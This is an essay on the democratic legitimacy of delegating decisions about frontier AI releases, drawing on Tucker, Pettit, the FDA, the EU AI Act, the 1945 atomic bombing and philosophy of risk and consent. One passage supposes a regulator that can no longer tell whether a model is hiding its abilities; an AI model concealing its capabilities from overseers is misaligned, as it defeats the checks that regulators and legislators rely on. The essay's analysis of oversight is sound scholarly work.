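Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that too much power already lies in unelected hands. He doesn't think expertise alone justifies delegation. He points out in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, that experts could instead publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

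His reason is that politicians have difficulty keeping promises. A government gains by cutting interest rates before an election, because people feel richer for a few months before prices rise. Employers and unions know this, so they don't believe a politician's promise of low inflation, and they raise prices and wages to protect themselves. A central banker with a secure job, and a reputation that depends on meeting an inflation target, can make the same promise and expect people to believe it.

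Governments struggle to keep promises in every field, so this argument alone would justify handing nearly everything to technocrats. Tucker therefore adds two restrictions. The public must already broadly agree on the aim, and the experts must not make big choices about basic values or about who gets what. Nobody campaigns for high inflation, so a central bank can pursue low inflation on everyone's behalf. Americans disagree deeply about environmental policy, so he would give elected politicians more control over it.

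Once legislators decide to delegate a power, Tucker wants them to debate it in public and set an aim clear enough for outsiders to check. The agency should publish the principles it will follow, and its members should vote as equals after discussion, so that their disagreements become visible. It should also disclose enough for legislators to decide whether to keep the arrangement, change it or end it. Many American agencies lack a clear aim. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", which could justify almost anything.

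The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the idea that people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. His example in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) is the drawing of electoral boundaries. Politicians who drew their own would be judging their own case, so many countries give the job to a commission. Parliament keeps ultimate control, and the commission has to justify its decisions under guidelines that all parties have accepted.

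Pettit believes elections are good at finding policies that people want, but less good at catching policies that serve only a majority or a few insiders. To catch those, people need to be able to take a challenge to someone independent of whoever made the decision. He compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper. Writers take more care because they know editors can reject or change their articles. Editors also share responsibility for the articles they let through unchanged. In a later lecture, *Democracy* (2024), Pettit favors appointing specialists over electing them because elections would give them motives at odds with their job.

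Between them, Tucker and Pettit set four conditions: the experts have a limited mandate, they give reasons for what they do, people can contest their decisions, and elected representatives can revoke the power. Tucker thinks that if the public hasn't decided an agency's purpose, judges can't make up for that by checking that the agency has obeyed the law. Pettit relies more on the right to object. A populist might complain that citizens with this right could stop bad policies for decades without getting the one they want. Pettit relies on elections to let citizens choose policies, which is reasonable only where the candidates offer a real choice.

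### How a drug gets approved

The FDA meets the four conditions fairly well. Its mandate comes from Congress, which forbids companies to sell a new drug until the agency has found it safe and, under a 1962 law, has seen substantial evidence that it works. The agency doesn't set drug prices. It publishes its scientists' reviews of the drugs it approves. If it rejects a drug, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court, and outsiders can petition the agency. The agency can withdraw an approval, and Congress can rewrite the law. The president can also dismiss the FDA's commissioner, so the FDA isn't an independent agency in Tucker's sense and needs less justification than a central bank.

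The approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, strained this arrangement. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was unsure and nobody said yes. The FDA still approved the drug the following June, under a rule that accepts evidence of a likely benefit. Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, declined to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". The manufacturer discontinued Aduhelm in 2024.

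The FDA may well have been wrong in this case. But its advisers had met and voted in public, so doctors and patients could see that it had overruled them. Other public bodies could then limit the damage without the FDA's permission.

### The same conditions for a frontier model

OpenAI's release of Astra fails the first condition, since no public body gave the company a mandate to decide how much risk other people should carry. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI teams that prepared for very powerful AI, describes how the company drew up its own rules. He was disturbed that the first draft of the Preparedness Framework didn't rule out releasing a model at the Critical level, and he recalls a senior executive asking whether he could imagine wanting to release one. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless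 it could reduce the risk. Employees therefore had some power to contest the rules, but it was fragile. At the time, departing staff risked losing shares worth millions of dollars if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this practice after it became public.

One remedy would be a public body for AI like the FDA. *Democratising AI* (2023) mentions this idea among ways to use existing democratic institutions. Tucker's argument about promises fits this case fairly well. Companies and governments can easily promise to stop at a dangerous level, but they will find it painful to stop when a rival is close behind. An official who holds no shares and faces no election is more likely to keep the promise.

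The mandate would be harder to write because a drug company names a disease and tests the drug on people who have it, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. If Congress told an agency to make sure that models are "safe", the agency would have to decide for itself what safety means and how much of it is worth delaying a cure for cancer. Tucker's approach to banking suggests a solution. He would have politicians decide how severe a shock the banks must be able to survive, given the cost to the economy, and let regulators work out how to get there. Similarly, a legislature could forbid the general release of any model that helps untrained people break into a realistic copy of a hospital network in more than, say, one attempt in a thousand. Legislators would then be accountable for the limit and experts for the test.

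Some of OpenAI's other choices would have to go back to elected politicians. When the company picks which security workers get its strongest tools, it decides whose computers will be safer. Tucker would not leave a choice about who gets what even to an independent agency.

Secrecy makes accountability harder in AI, as it does in banking. According to Tucker, bank supervisors insist they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition, so nobody can judge their work until the bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it conflicts with democratic values. An AI regulator would be running the same kind of regime if it read OpenAI's confidential report on Astra's safeguards and announced only that it was satisfied.

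All four conditions could also fail at once. Rost notes that delegation works because whoever lends the power can monitor the borrower, assess its performance and take the power back. Each of these checks depends on somebody understanding what is going on, so they are less independent than they seem. Rost expects them to weaken together under a superintelligent government. Something similar could happen to a regulator that can no longer tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. It would publish poor reasons for its decisions, judges would have nothing better to go on, and legislators wouldn't know when to step in.

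### What outsiders can check now

Elected legislators in the European Union have delegated some power over frontier models to the European Commission. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the right to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require the company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

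The duties themselves began a year earlier. The European Commission explains that companies must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks. The Commission therefore hears about a model before release, when the public usually knows nothing about it. But a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model, so this is quite unlike drug approval.

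This comes closer to meeting the four conditions than anything else now in force. The mandate is fairly limited, though "systemic risk" is a broad phrase. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone enforces these rules and is also responsible for the guidelines and codes of practice that shape how they work. Tucker would probably want legislators to settle more of those details. As for contesting decisions, the Commission published draft procedures in March that give companies rights of defence, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported. A hospital that thought the Commission too lenient would find it harder to contest a decision, because EU law generally lets outsiders challenge one in court only if it concerns them directly and individually.

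European legislators can also take the powers back. They have already changed the Act once, through the "digital omnibus", which took effect in July and delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had explained that this delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. It presents staffing as a greater concern, citing a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. An understaffed office may have to accept a company's own account of its model, whatever powers the law gives it.

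American checks are weaker. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An auditor may well get better reasons from a company than it would otherwise give. But Congress granted no power through the accord, so it has none to revoke, and a citizen who thinks a company has broken the accord can't take it to court.

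Illinois legislators took up the same subject in a bill, SB 315. A statute has advantages over an accord because it binds companies that never signed anything, and later legislators can amend or repeal it. Pettit would ask who can challenge the decisions officials make under the statute, and Tucker would ask whether those officials may stop a release or only find out about one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who would see more than almost any other outsiders. If these evaluators may publish what they find, they could help considerably to meet the second condition, giving reasons. But they have no mandate from the public, and Karpf's doubts about their independence remain.

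*Democratising AI* points out that democratic institutions can decide only for people within the borders of democratic societies, and most of these arrangements also share that limit. Europeans can delegate power over Astra's sale in Europe, but a bank in Brazil or a hospital in Vietnam gets whatever protection happens to follow from that.

### Is more participation worth the trouble?

If delegated power is the best route to legitimacy, there may be little point in inviting the public into AI companies. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks the demand for wider participation rests on weak grounds, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions and use so many resources that it would create injustices of its own. He also calls the demand morally myopic and thinks participation is the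 wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out Himmelreich's argument that the grounds for requiring participation are weak. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so requiring it for a particular kind of power needs a justification. The justification might be that the power coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives, or draws them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI adds any of these. If a court uses an algorithm to decide who stays in jail before trial, it is still the court that coerces people, and the law already governs courts.

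He wants the administrative and executive parts of government to become more democratic than they are now, which is quite close to what Tucker and Pettit want.

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept many of his objections, including his objection to involving everybody. But they think AI does coerce people, in the sense that nobody in a modern society can opt out once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. This stretches the word, since being unable to avoid something isn't the same as being ordered to do it. Their better reply is that AI's pervasive effects can't be attributed to society alone, because developers build values into a system, for example when they decide what counts as a "fair" result.

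Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think Himmelreich has misunderstood the problem. They think the question is whether someone has gained a new power over someone else. For example, American judges have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant is dangerous. The judges' power was already legitimate, but Northpointe, the company that designed COMPAS, gained an influence over people's liberty that the state used to have. This new relation between the company and the defendants needs its own justification.

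Stone and Mittelstadt also say that people may go on using powers that the law has already made legitimate, such as an employer's power to hire and fire. OpenAI could argue that the public's institutions have already given it permission, because the law has long allowed companies to sell software. But under Tucker's conditions, this permission does not seem to amount to a mandate. Legislators who allowed firms to sell software such as spreadsheets never considered whether one firm should decide who gets tools for hacking hospitals, and they set no objective by which anybody could judge its choices.

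Some people who want democratic control share Himmelreich's worry about its burdens. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes indirect democratic oversight for that reason, though it adds that AI could make it much easier to object. For example, someone whose loan application a system rejects might question the system and appeal on the spot. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, concede that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but they consider eight common arguments against it to be misconceptions. An essay published by Publix admits that democratic institutions are slow, polarised and open to misinformation, but argues that control by company boards is worse.

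Consulting the public would not give a company a mandate. *Power to the People?* (2022) holds that activities convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

### When there is no time to ask

Every check on power takes time, and gridlock could be fatal in an emergency. Pettit's *Dispersing Power within the State* discusses the complaint that dividing power causes gridlock by creating too many veto points.

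John Locke addressed the problem in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that legislatures don't always sit and are usually too large and slow for urgent business, much as Amodei says now. Locke therefore allowed the executive a power he called prerogative, to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against the law. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The people may judge afterwards whether the executive acted for their good. If the ruler won't accept their verdict, Locke thought they had no court on earth to go to and could only "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant rebellion.

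A technology company can't claim prerogative in Locke's sense, because he gave it to rulers who already held office with the people's trust. The man with the axe in his example is acting for a government.

Later constitutions were meant to replace rebellion with a vote. Congress was not in session when the American Civil War began in April 1861, and President Lincoln enlarged the army and navy, though only Congress had the power to do so. When Congress met in July, he told it that he trusted it to ratify these measures, and it did in August. The French government can declare a state of emergency on its own, but only parliament can extend it beyond twelve days. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, to almost two years. Legislators rarely want the blame for ending an emergency too soon, so later approval is easier to get than it should be.

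Tucker prefers to have a rule already in place for cases where a central bank could contain a disaster only by exceeding its powers. The rule would let elected politicians extend those powers for a time. If the bank has the legal power but would be using it in a way nobody had imagined, he thinks it should consult the politicians first.

Congress has done something similar for medicines. In 2004 it gave the FDA the power to authorise unapproved drugs and vaccines in a declared emergency, if they may be effective and their likely benefits outweigh the risks, and to revoke those authorisations. The FDA therefore didn't need a new power when the Covid-19 pandemic began. In March 2020 it used the existing one to allow hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation in June, after trials suggested that the drug didn't help them.

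Legislators could approve emergency action on AI in the same way. They might allow an agency to order a company to switch off a model for 14 days if the model has attacked outside systems. The order would lapse unless a court confirmed it. They might also let a company give a dangerous model to defenders early if an attack is already under way and the agency agrees. Either rule would let experts act within hours on a decision legislators had made months before.

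Advance approval also eases the problem of secrecy. Saunders suggests asking people about a range of hypothetical situations before any of them is possible, so that an enemy can't learn from the questions which one has come true. He doesn't think the fear of leaks should be decisive in every case, and he wants those who cite it to identify a specific threat based on actual intelligence.

### The atomic bomb in 1945

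Almost all the reasons people now give for leaving AI to experts also applied to the American government's decision to use the atomic bomb. The stakes were enormous, the science was difficult, the country was at war, and secrecy seemed essential. The experts also worked for an elected government.

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up a group to advise President Truman on the atomic bomb. He called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body after the war. Its eight members included three leading scientific administrators and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. Four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee. On June 1 it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, with a war plant surrounded by workers' houses as the target.

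Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb in Chicago disagreed. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, argued in a report of June 11 that a surprise attack would destroy other countries' trust and start an arms race. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to observers from other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The government could then consider public opinion, they said, before deciding whether to use the bomb on Japan. Oppenheimer's panel answered that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. But it added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions the bomb raised.

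In July, Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first urged President Roosevelt to pursue the project, organised a petition to Truman. Seventy scientists signed it, asking him not to use the bomb unless he had publicly offered Japan detailed terms and Japan had refused them. The petition never reached Truman, and Saunders writes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. Ralph Bard, the navy's member of the Interim Committee, also came to think that Japan should be warned. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people.

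The legal chain of delegation was mostly sound. Congress had declared war, voters had elected Roosevelt and Truman in 1944, and the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Yet the decision did badly on all four conditions. The mandate to win the war hardly limited the use of a new kind of weapon. The government gave its reasons only after the bombs had fallen. People who tried to contest the decision had to appeal to the officials they were opposing. Congress couldn't have revoked a power that most of its members, apart from a few leaders, didn't know existed. Truman himself learned the details of the project only after he became president.

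In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl worried that Americans, who had formally left nuclear decisions to their president and his advisers, knew too little about the choices to instruct or judge them. He thought it misleading to call this ordinary delegation. People who delegate a power ordinarily know what they have handed over and can take it back, but most Americans in 1945 did not know the atomic bomb existed until it was used.

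Defenders of the secrecy can answer that a public debate would have warned Japan and perhaps the Soviet Union. But this doesn't explain why Truman never saw the petition, which its authors had kept secret, or why so few members of Congress knew. Saunders argues that any serious doubt about whether Congress would approve was a reason to inform it.

### Ratifying what nobody can undo

The American public approved of the bombing afterwards. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% supported it and 10% opposed it. But they were judging a weapon that seemed to have just ended the war, and the government was still keeping Franck's report secret from them. The people with the most at stake had lived in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Americans couldn't approve the bombing on their behalf.

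Ratification makes more sense in private business. If an agent buys a house in a client's name without permission, the client can adopt the purchase, or refuse it and leave the agent to pay. The client's approval means something because he could still refuse. If 85% of Americans had rejected the atomic bombings in August 1945, their disapproval could not have reversed the deaths.

A later judgement can still do some good, though it can't give the original act the approval it lacked. Legislators can punish or excuse the people who acted, compensate the survivors and change who decides next time. In 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. People who expect such a judgement may also be more careful beforehand, like the writers in Pettit's example who know an editor will read their work.

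The public's representatives have more power when an irreversible act is one of a series. An order of July 25 told the air force to drop the first bomb after about August 3 and further bombs as soon as they were ready, so nobody in Washington had to make a separate decision about Nagasaki. On August 10 Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. If he had given that order three days earlier, he would have had to decide whether to bomb Nagasaki, and he would have known what had happened to Hiroshima.

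A legislature that writes emergency rules for AI could use the same distinction. It could let officials shut down a model and seek approval afterwards, because the company can switch it back on if approval is denied. It could also let a company give a model to a few defenders for two weeks before seeking approval, though an attacker who got hold of it could do harm in that time. Publishing a model's weights would need permission first, because nobody can recall them.

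## Whether putting people at risk requires their consent

If a legislature allowed a company to publish a model's weights and years passed without anyone getting hurt, it isn't obvious that anybody would have a complaint. On one view everybody would, because the company risked their lives, and it makes no difference that nobody was hurt.

### Gambling with other people's lives

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to AGI developers risking other people's lives without their consent. The writer doesn't mind people risking their own lives for a chance to get rich. But a developer who accepts even a small chance of human extinction also risks the lives of people who have never heard of AI. The writer doesn't think that sharing the benefits with them would make this acceptable, and compares it to a stranger drugging a short-sighted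 person in an alley and performing laser eye surgery. The patient might wake up with perfect sight and would still have every right to be angry.

A developer may never hurt anyone, whereas the stranger who performs the surgery certainly cuts into somebody's eyes. A closer case is a man who points a revolver with 100,000 chambers and one bullet at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbour is unhurt and never finds out, yet most people would say that the man wronged him. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains such cases by comparing a risk to a trap on a path, which takes away a safe route even if the walker steps over it.

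The essay is about a machine that could remake the world very quickly. The writer thinks releasing it would be aggressive even if it obeyed its makers perfectly, because they could then impose their values on everyone else. In a thought experiment, a developer is about to press the button that releases the machine. All eight billion people file past, and each hears what the button does and may shoot the developer to stop it. The writer guesses the developer would be dead before the hundredth person's turn.

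This thought experiment gives everyone on Earth a veto, though the writer admits that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention. One reader replied that the argument also seems to count against industrialisation, and that people should be free to build and sell technologies within the law. The writer answered that the essay was mostly about a machine that would let the winner take everything. Astra gives nobody that kind of power, so this objection to its release can only be about the risk.

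Another reader pointed out that nobody blames the Wright brothers for aerial bombing. The writer replied that people building AGI already discuss how someone could use it to control the world, so they can't claim they never thought about it. The same reply applies to OpenAI, which described in its system card how Astra could attack computers.

### Why everyone can't have a veto

Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that somebody there will die. This is awkward for people who believe in strong individual rights, because if any chance of violating someone's rights is already a violation, nobody may drive. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked how small a chance still counts as a violation.

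One solution is to set a probability, perhaps one in a million, below which imposing a risk doesn't require consent. Nozick thought that believers in rights had no principled way to do this. They hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they set no minimum for harm, and it is hard to see why they should set one for probability. He also considered letting people impose risks on others if they compensate anyone they hurt. That works fairly well for dented cars, but nobody can compensate the dead, and few companies could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

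Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that requiring consent from everyone affected by a risk would create "a society of stalemates". One person could stop another from driving, and the driver could stop her from heating her house with coal. Hansson therefore proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that other considerations can override this right. Anyone who wants to expose others to danger must show why the right is overridden. He calls the task of determining when it is overridden the exemption problem.

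Hansson observes that supporters of nuclear power talk about how small the risks are, while opponents object to the act of taking them. A company that reports a small risk has addressed only the supporters' point. It still has to explain why it may expose a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith, to that risk.

### Three ways to justify one release

Suppose a release gives each of 300 million people ten extra days of healthy life, perhaps through better medicine, but also exposes each to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Hansson reports that 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million are the two most common proposals for the level at which a risk of death starts to matter. He adds that such figures describe what people accept, not what they ought to accept.

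The deaths would be independent of one another if the model occasionally gave fatal medical advice, but linked if they came from a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody used it to make a plague that killed everyone.

| | Independent deaths | Linked deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average number of deaths | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.999% |
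| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 0.001% |

**Expected benefit.** The simplest way to judge the release is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If a death means the loss of 40 years of healthy life, each person loses about three and a half hours on average from the risk and gains ten days in return. The whole population gains 8.2 million years and loses 120,000. By this standard the release is clearly right, and the company doesn't need anyone's consent.

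The result can hold despite a good deal of error. Hansson warns that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company is wrong and the true risk of death is 1 in 100. Each person's overall risk rises to about 11 in 100,000, an average loss of 1.6 days, which is still much less than ten.

But the sum leaves out who gains and who loses. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and letting the gas out would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one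 person.

The AI release can be unfair in a similar way. Suppose 100 million people get 30 days each and the other 200 million get nothing, while everyone carries the same risk as before. The total benefit hasn't changed, so anyone who only adds up benefits must consider the two releases equally good.

Contractualists look for rules that no one could reasonably reject. Some apply this test beforehand, when nobody knows who will die. The original release then passes easily because everyone gets the same favourable balance of risk and benefit, but the unequal release fails because 200 million people get only the risk.

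The philosopher Johann Frick defends this approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a million children threatened by a deadly virus and doctors who must choose between two vaccines. One is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick would choose it because it gives every child better prospects.

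Other contractualists judge a risk by how people end up. If the deaths from the AI release are independent, about 3,000 people will almost certainly die, and each could complain that she lost 40 years of life so that others could gain ten days. If the AI weren't released, nobody would have nearly as strong a complaint about missing out on ten days. This view seems to forbid the release, but it also seems to forbid most motorways, which is a serious drawback.

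Hypothetical consent leads to a similar disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes how John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi thought these people would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the best average outcome, so they would approve the AI release. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, so they would apparently refuse, since the worst position here is that of someone the model kills. However, Rawls assumed that they had no probabilities to use, and he was thinking of whole societies, not products. Hansson concludes that nobody has yet shown that people with different attitudes to danger would agree on which risks to allow.

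Hansson reaches his own answer by revising a series of simpler rules. A rule that allows any risk outweighed by a benefit to somebody would let one person suffer for another's gain. A rule that requires the benefit to go to the person at risk would stop strangers from driving near her, because their trips don't benefit her. But she also drives and exposes them to the same danger, so everyone can gain from a fair exchange in which they allow each other to drive.

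People in modern societies also exchange different kinds of risk. A woman may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while a man far away lives beside a factory that makes something she does use. Each may benefit from a system that permits both factories. Hansson's last revision addresses societies where one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He requires the person at risk to get a fair share of the advantages, and so arrives at "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

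The first AI release could meet this standard, provided the company's profits didn't make the overall division unfair. The unequal release would fail unless the 200 million got something else in return, perhaps benefits from other technologies whose risks fall on the 100 million who come out ahead here. Hansson's rule requires someone to assess the whole exchange, which makes it more plausible than simply adding up risks and benefits, but much harder to apply. A company could always claim that the people at risk will benefit eventually, so the result depends heavily on who checks that claim.

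### Three thousand deaths or 300 million

Each person's prospects are the same whether the deaths are independent or linked. Contractualists who judge before the event must therefore treat the two cases alike, as must anyone who only counts expected deaths. Yet many people think the linked case is much worse. If 3,000 people die separately, their families mourn them, doctors find out what went wrong and the country carries on, but if all 300 million die, the country ends and any future generations they would have had are never born.

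Someone who judges by expected benefit can account for this by assigning those further losses a value, but on the standard theory she can't give a disaster extra weight merely because many people die at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The first risk causes twice as many deaths on average, so she must choose the second. Many cautious people would choose the first, and the encyclopedia counts it against the theory that this choice is ruled out.

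Hansson gives another reason to treat the cases differently. People usually defend adding up expected losses by saying that actual losses will be close to the average in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people a year will live. Likewise, deaths in the independent case would almost certainly number between 2,800 and 3,200, so a government would know roughly what it was accepting. In the linked case, either nobody or everybody would die, and 3,000 is only the average of those outcomes. Good luck with other decisions can't make up for losing everyone, and Hansson says that nothing can average out an event like a nuclear war.

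His rule about fair exchange doesn't cover this difference, but it is easy to extend. People put up with risks from others because they expect to benefit from the arrangement over time, and a disaster that kills everybody ends the arrangement.

Contractualists who judge by how people end up may reach the opposite conclusion. In the independent case, someone is practically certain to have a complaint about being killed, while in the linked case there is a 99.999% chance that nobody will. If these contractualists discount complaints by the probability that anyone will have them, they should find the plague easier to justify than the bad medical advice. This makes some sense, since people who risk the plague aren't knowingly sacrificing a few for the many, but it leaves out most of what makes the plague frightening.

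Risks can also seem independent when they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion only if the failures are independent, and if the valves are in the same factory hall, one fire can destroy them all. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they are likely to have the same faults. To justify a release, a developer therefore has to show how many people could die together, not just that the release is no more dangerous to each person than driving.

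### What a 60% vote adds

Suppose the 300 million vote on the release, and 60% accept it. If the deaths are independent, about 1,200 of the 3,000 dead will be among the 120 million people who refused.

A fair vote still gives the 120 million less reason to complain about who decided, though they may still complain about the risk. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that even people who use power over others well need a legitimate procedure and proper authority, because their power is otherwise in tension with those people's freedom, equality and collective self-determination.

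The strength of that complaint depends on what the people who refused get. If the ten days come from cheaper medicines that everyone can buy, they share in the exchange, and Hansson's rule can justify their exposure. If only users benefit, people who want nothing to do with the model carry the risk for other people's sake. Even a 90% majority can't make that fair, though it leaves fewer people in that position than a 60% majority does. The people who benefit could do more by compensating those who lose out, for example through a tax on the model's sales that pays for better hospital security.

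A majority vote can authorize a risk without everyone's consent. That may be enough for a modest risk that everyone shares and benefits from. It is much less clear that a 60% majority is entitled to accept even a tiny chance of killing the other 40%, when nobody can opt out and there may be no survivors to compensate.

### Using a product as a way of consenting

A company could claim consent without holding a vote by pointing to how many people use its products. About 100 million people were voluntarily using ChatGPT two months after its launch.

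People who used the model expected some benefit from it, which matters when weighing benefits against risks. But their use doesn't give consent for anyone else, just as someone who boards an aeroplane accepts the risk of a crash for herself and not for the people who live under the flight path. Even if 299 million of the 300 million used the model, that would not mean the remaining million had consented.

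People's use of a model is weak evidence that even they consent to its risks. Few will have read a long technical document about its dangers before using it. Some use it because their employer expects them to or because they would otherwise fall behind colleagues who do, just as a journalist may keep an account on a social network she wishes nobody had invented. And a person who willingly uses today's model to fix a spreadsheet hasn't agreed to let the company spend her subscription fee on building superintelligence.

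A company could get better consent from users for the risks that fall mainly on them, such as bad medical advice, by briefly describing those risks before they start and letting them refuse particular functions without losing the rest. Better consent from users would not cover risks that also fall on everyone else, such as a plague.

### New technology as an experiment on the public

People can't consent to dangers that nobody has found yet, even if they read the warnings carefully. Before car makers widely introduced airbags around 1990, safety engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including models of infants and pregnant women. Airbags still injured a considerable number of people, though most of the injuries were slight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers greatly reduced the injuries by studying real accidents, which means that drivers had been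 helping to test the airbags without knowing it.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel thinks that introducing many new technologies is a social experiment with the public as its subjects, whether or not anyone tells them. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to assess its risks and benefits reliably.

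Medical researchers must get consent from the people they experiment on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes the Nuremberg Code, which responded to cruel Nazi experiments by declaring that the subject's voluntary consent "is absolutely essential". A patient can refuse to join a drug trial without stopping it, but a bank's customer can't opt out of an experiment that is taking place on the whole internet. Applying the medical rule to AI would therefore give every individual a veto.

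Van de Poel replaces individual consent with sixteen conditions that a community can meet. To limit harm, experimenters should first learn what they can by safer means, then contain the dangers, expand gradually, monitor the results and be able to stop. Other conditions partly serve the purpose of consent. The subjects should know about the experiment, influence how it runs and be able to withdraw, and democratically legitimate bodies should approve it. Hazards and benefits should also be distributed fairly, with special protection for vulnerable people.

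When OpenAI released Astra, it did fairly well on the conditions about harm, because it limited access to the strongest functions and could still switch the service off. It did badly on the conditions that substitute for consent, because the public had no say in the release and people who dislike Astra can't opt out of living in a world with it.

These conditions work best for technologies that go wrong a little at a time. Engineers could learn from airbags because the first injuries were mostly minor. In the linked version of the 300 million example, the first bad result would be the whole disaster. Expanding gradually helps only if a small trial can reveal the danger without causing the disaster, so van de Poel's demand for safer ways of learning matters most for risks of this kind.

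### The people who go without

If the company withholds the model, the 300 million each lose ten days of healthy life, and nobody has asked them about that either. Together they lose 8.2 million years, the same as 205,000 deaths that each take away 40 years. One reader of the LessWrong essay complained that opponents of AGI would leave people to die of hunger and disease when AGI might have saved them.

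Anyone who judges only by expected benefit must treat deploying a model and withholding it alike, because a lost year of life counts the same whether the model caused the loss or would have prevented it. Most other views distinguish the two decisions. People have a claim that others not endanger them, but they don't usually have a claim to a product that somebody has decided not to sell. For example, a baker doesn't need anyone's consent to close for the afternoon, even if her customers have to go without bread.

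The difference shrinks when people have no alternative. If one company holds the only cure for a disease, it may be wrong to refuse to sell it, much as it is wrong to keep a rope from a drowning man. Lazar defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and such a company has that control whether or not it sells the cure. Withdrawing a model is also more serious than never offering it, because a hospital that has dismissed staff in reliance on the model may end up worse off than if it had never had it.

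A government ban differs from a company's decision to withhold its own model, which leaves other companies free to offer one. A legislature that forbids every company to sell and every patient to buy uses force against people who may all be willing. It needs authority and good reasons to do that, but it doesn't need each patient's consent, just as it doesn't need each driver's consent to set a speed limit.

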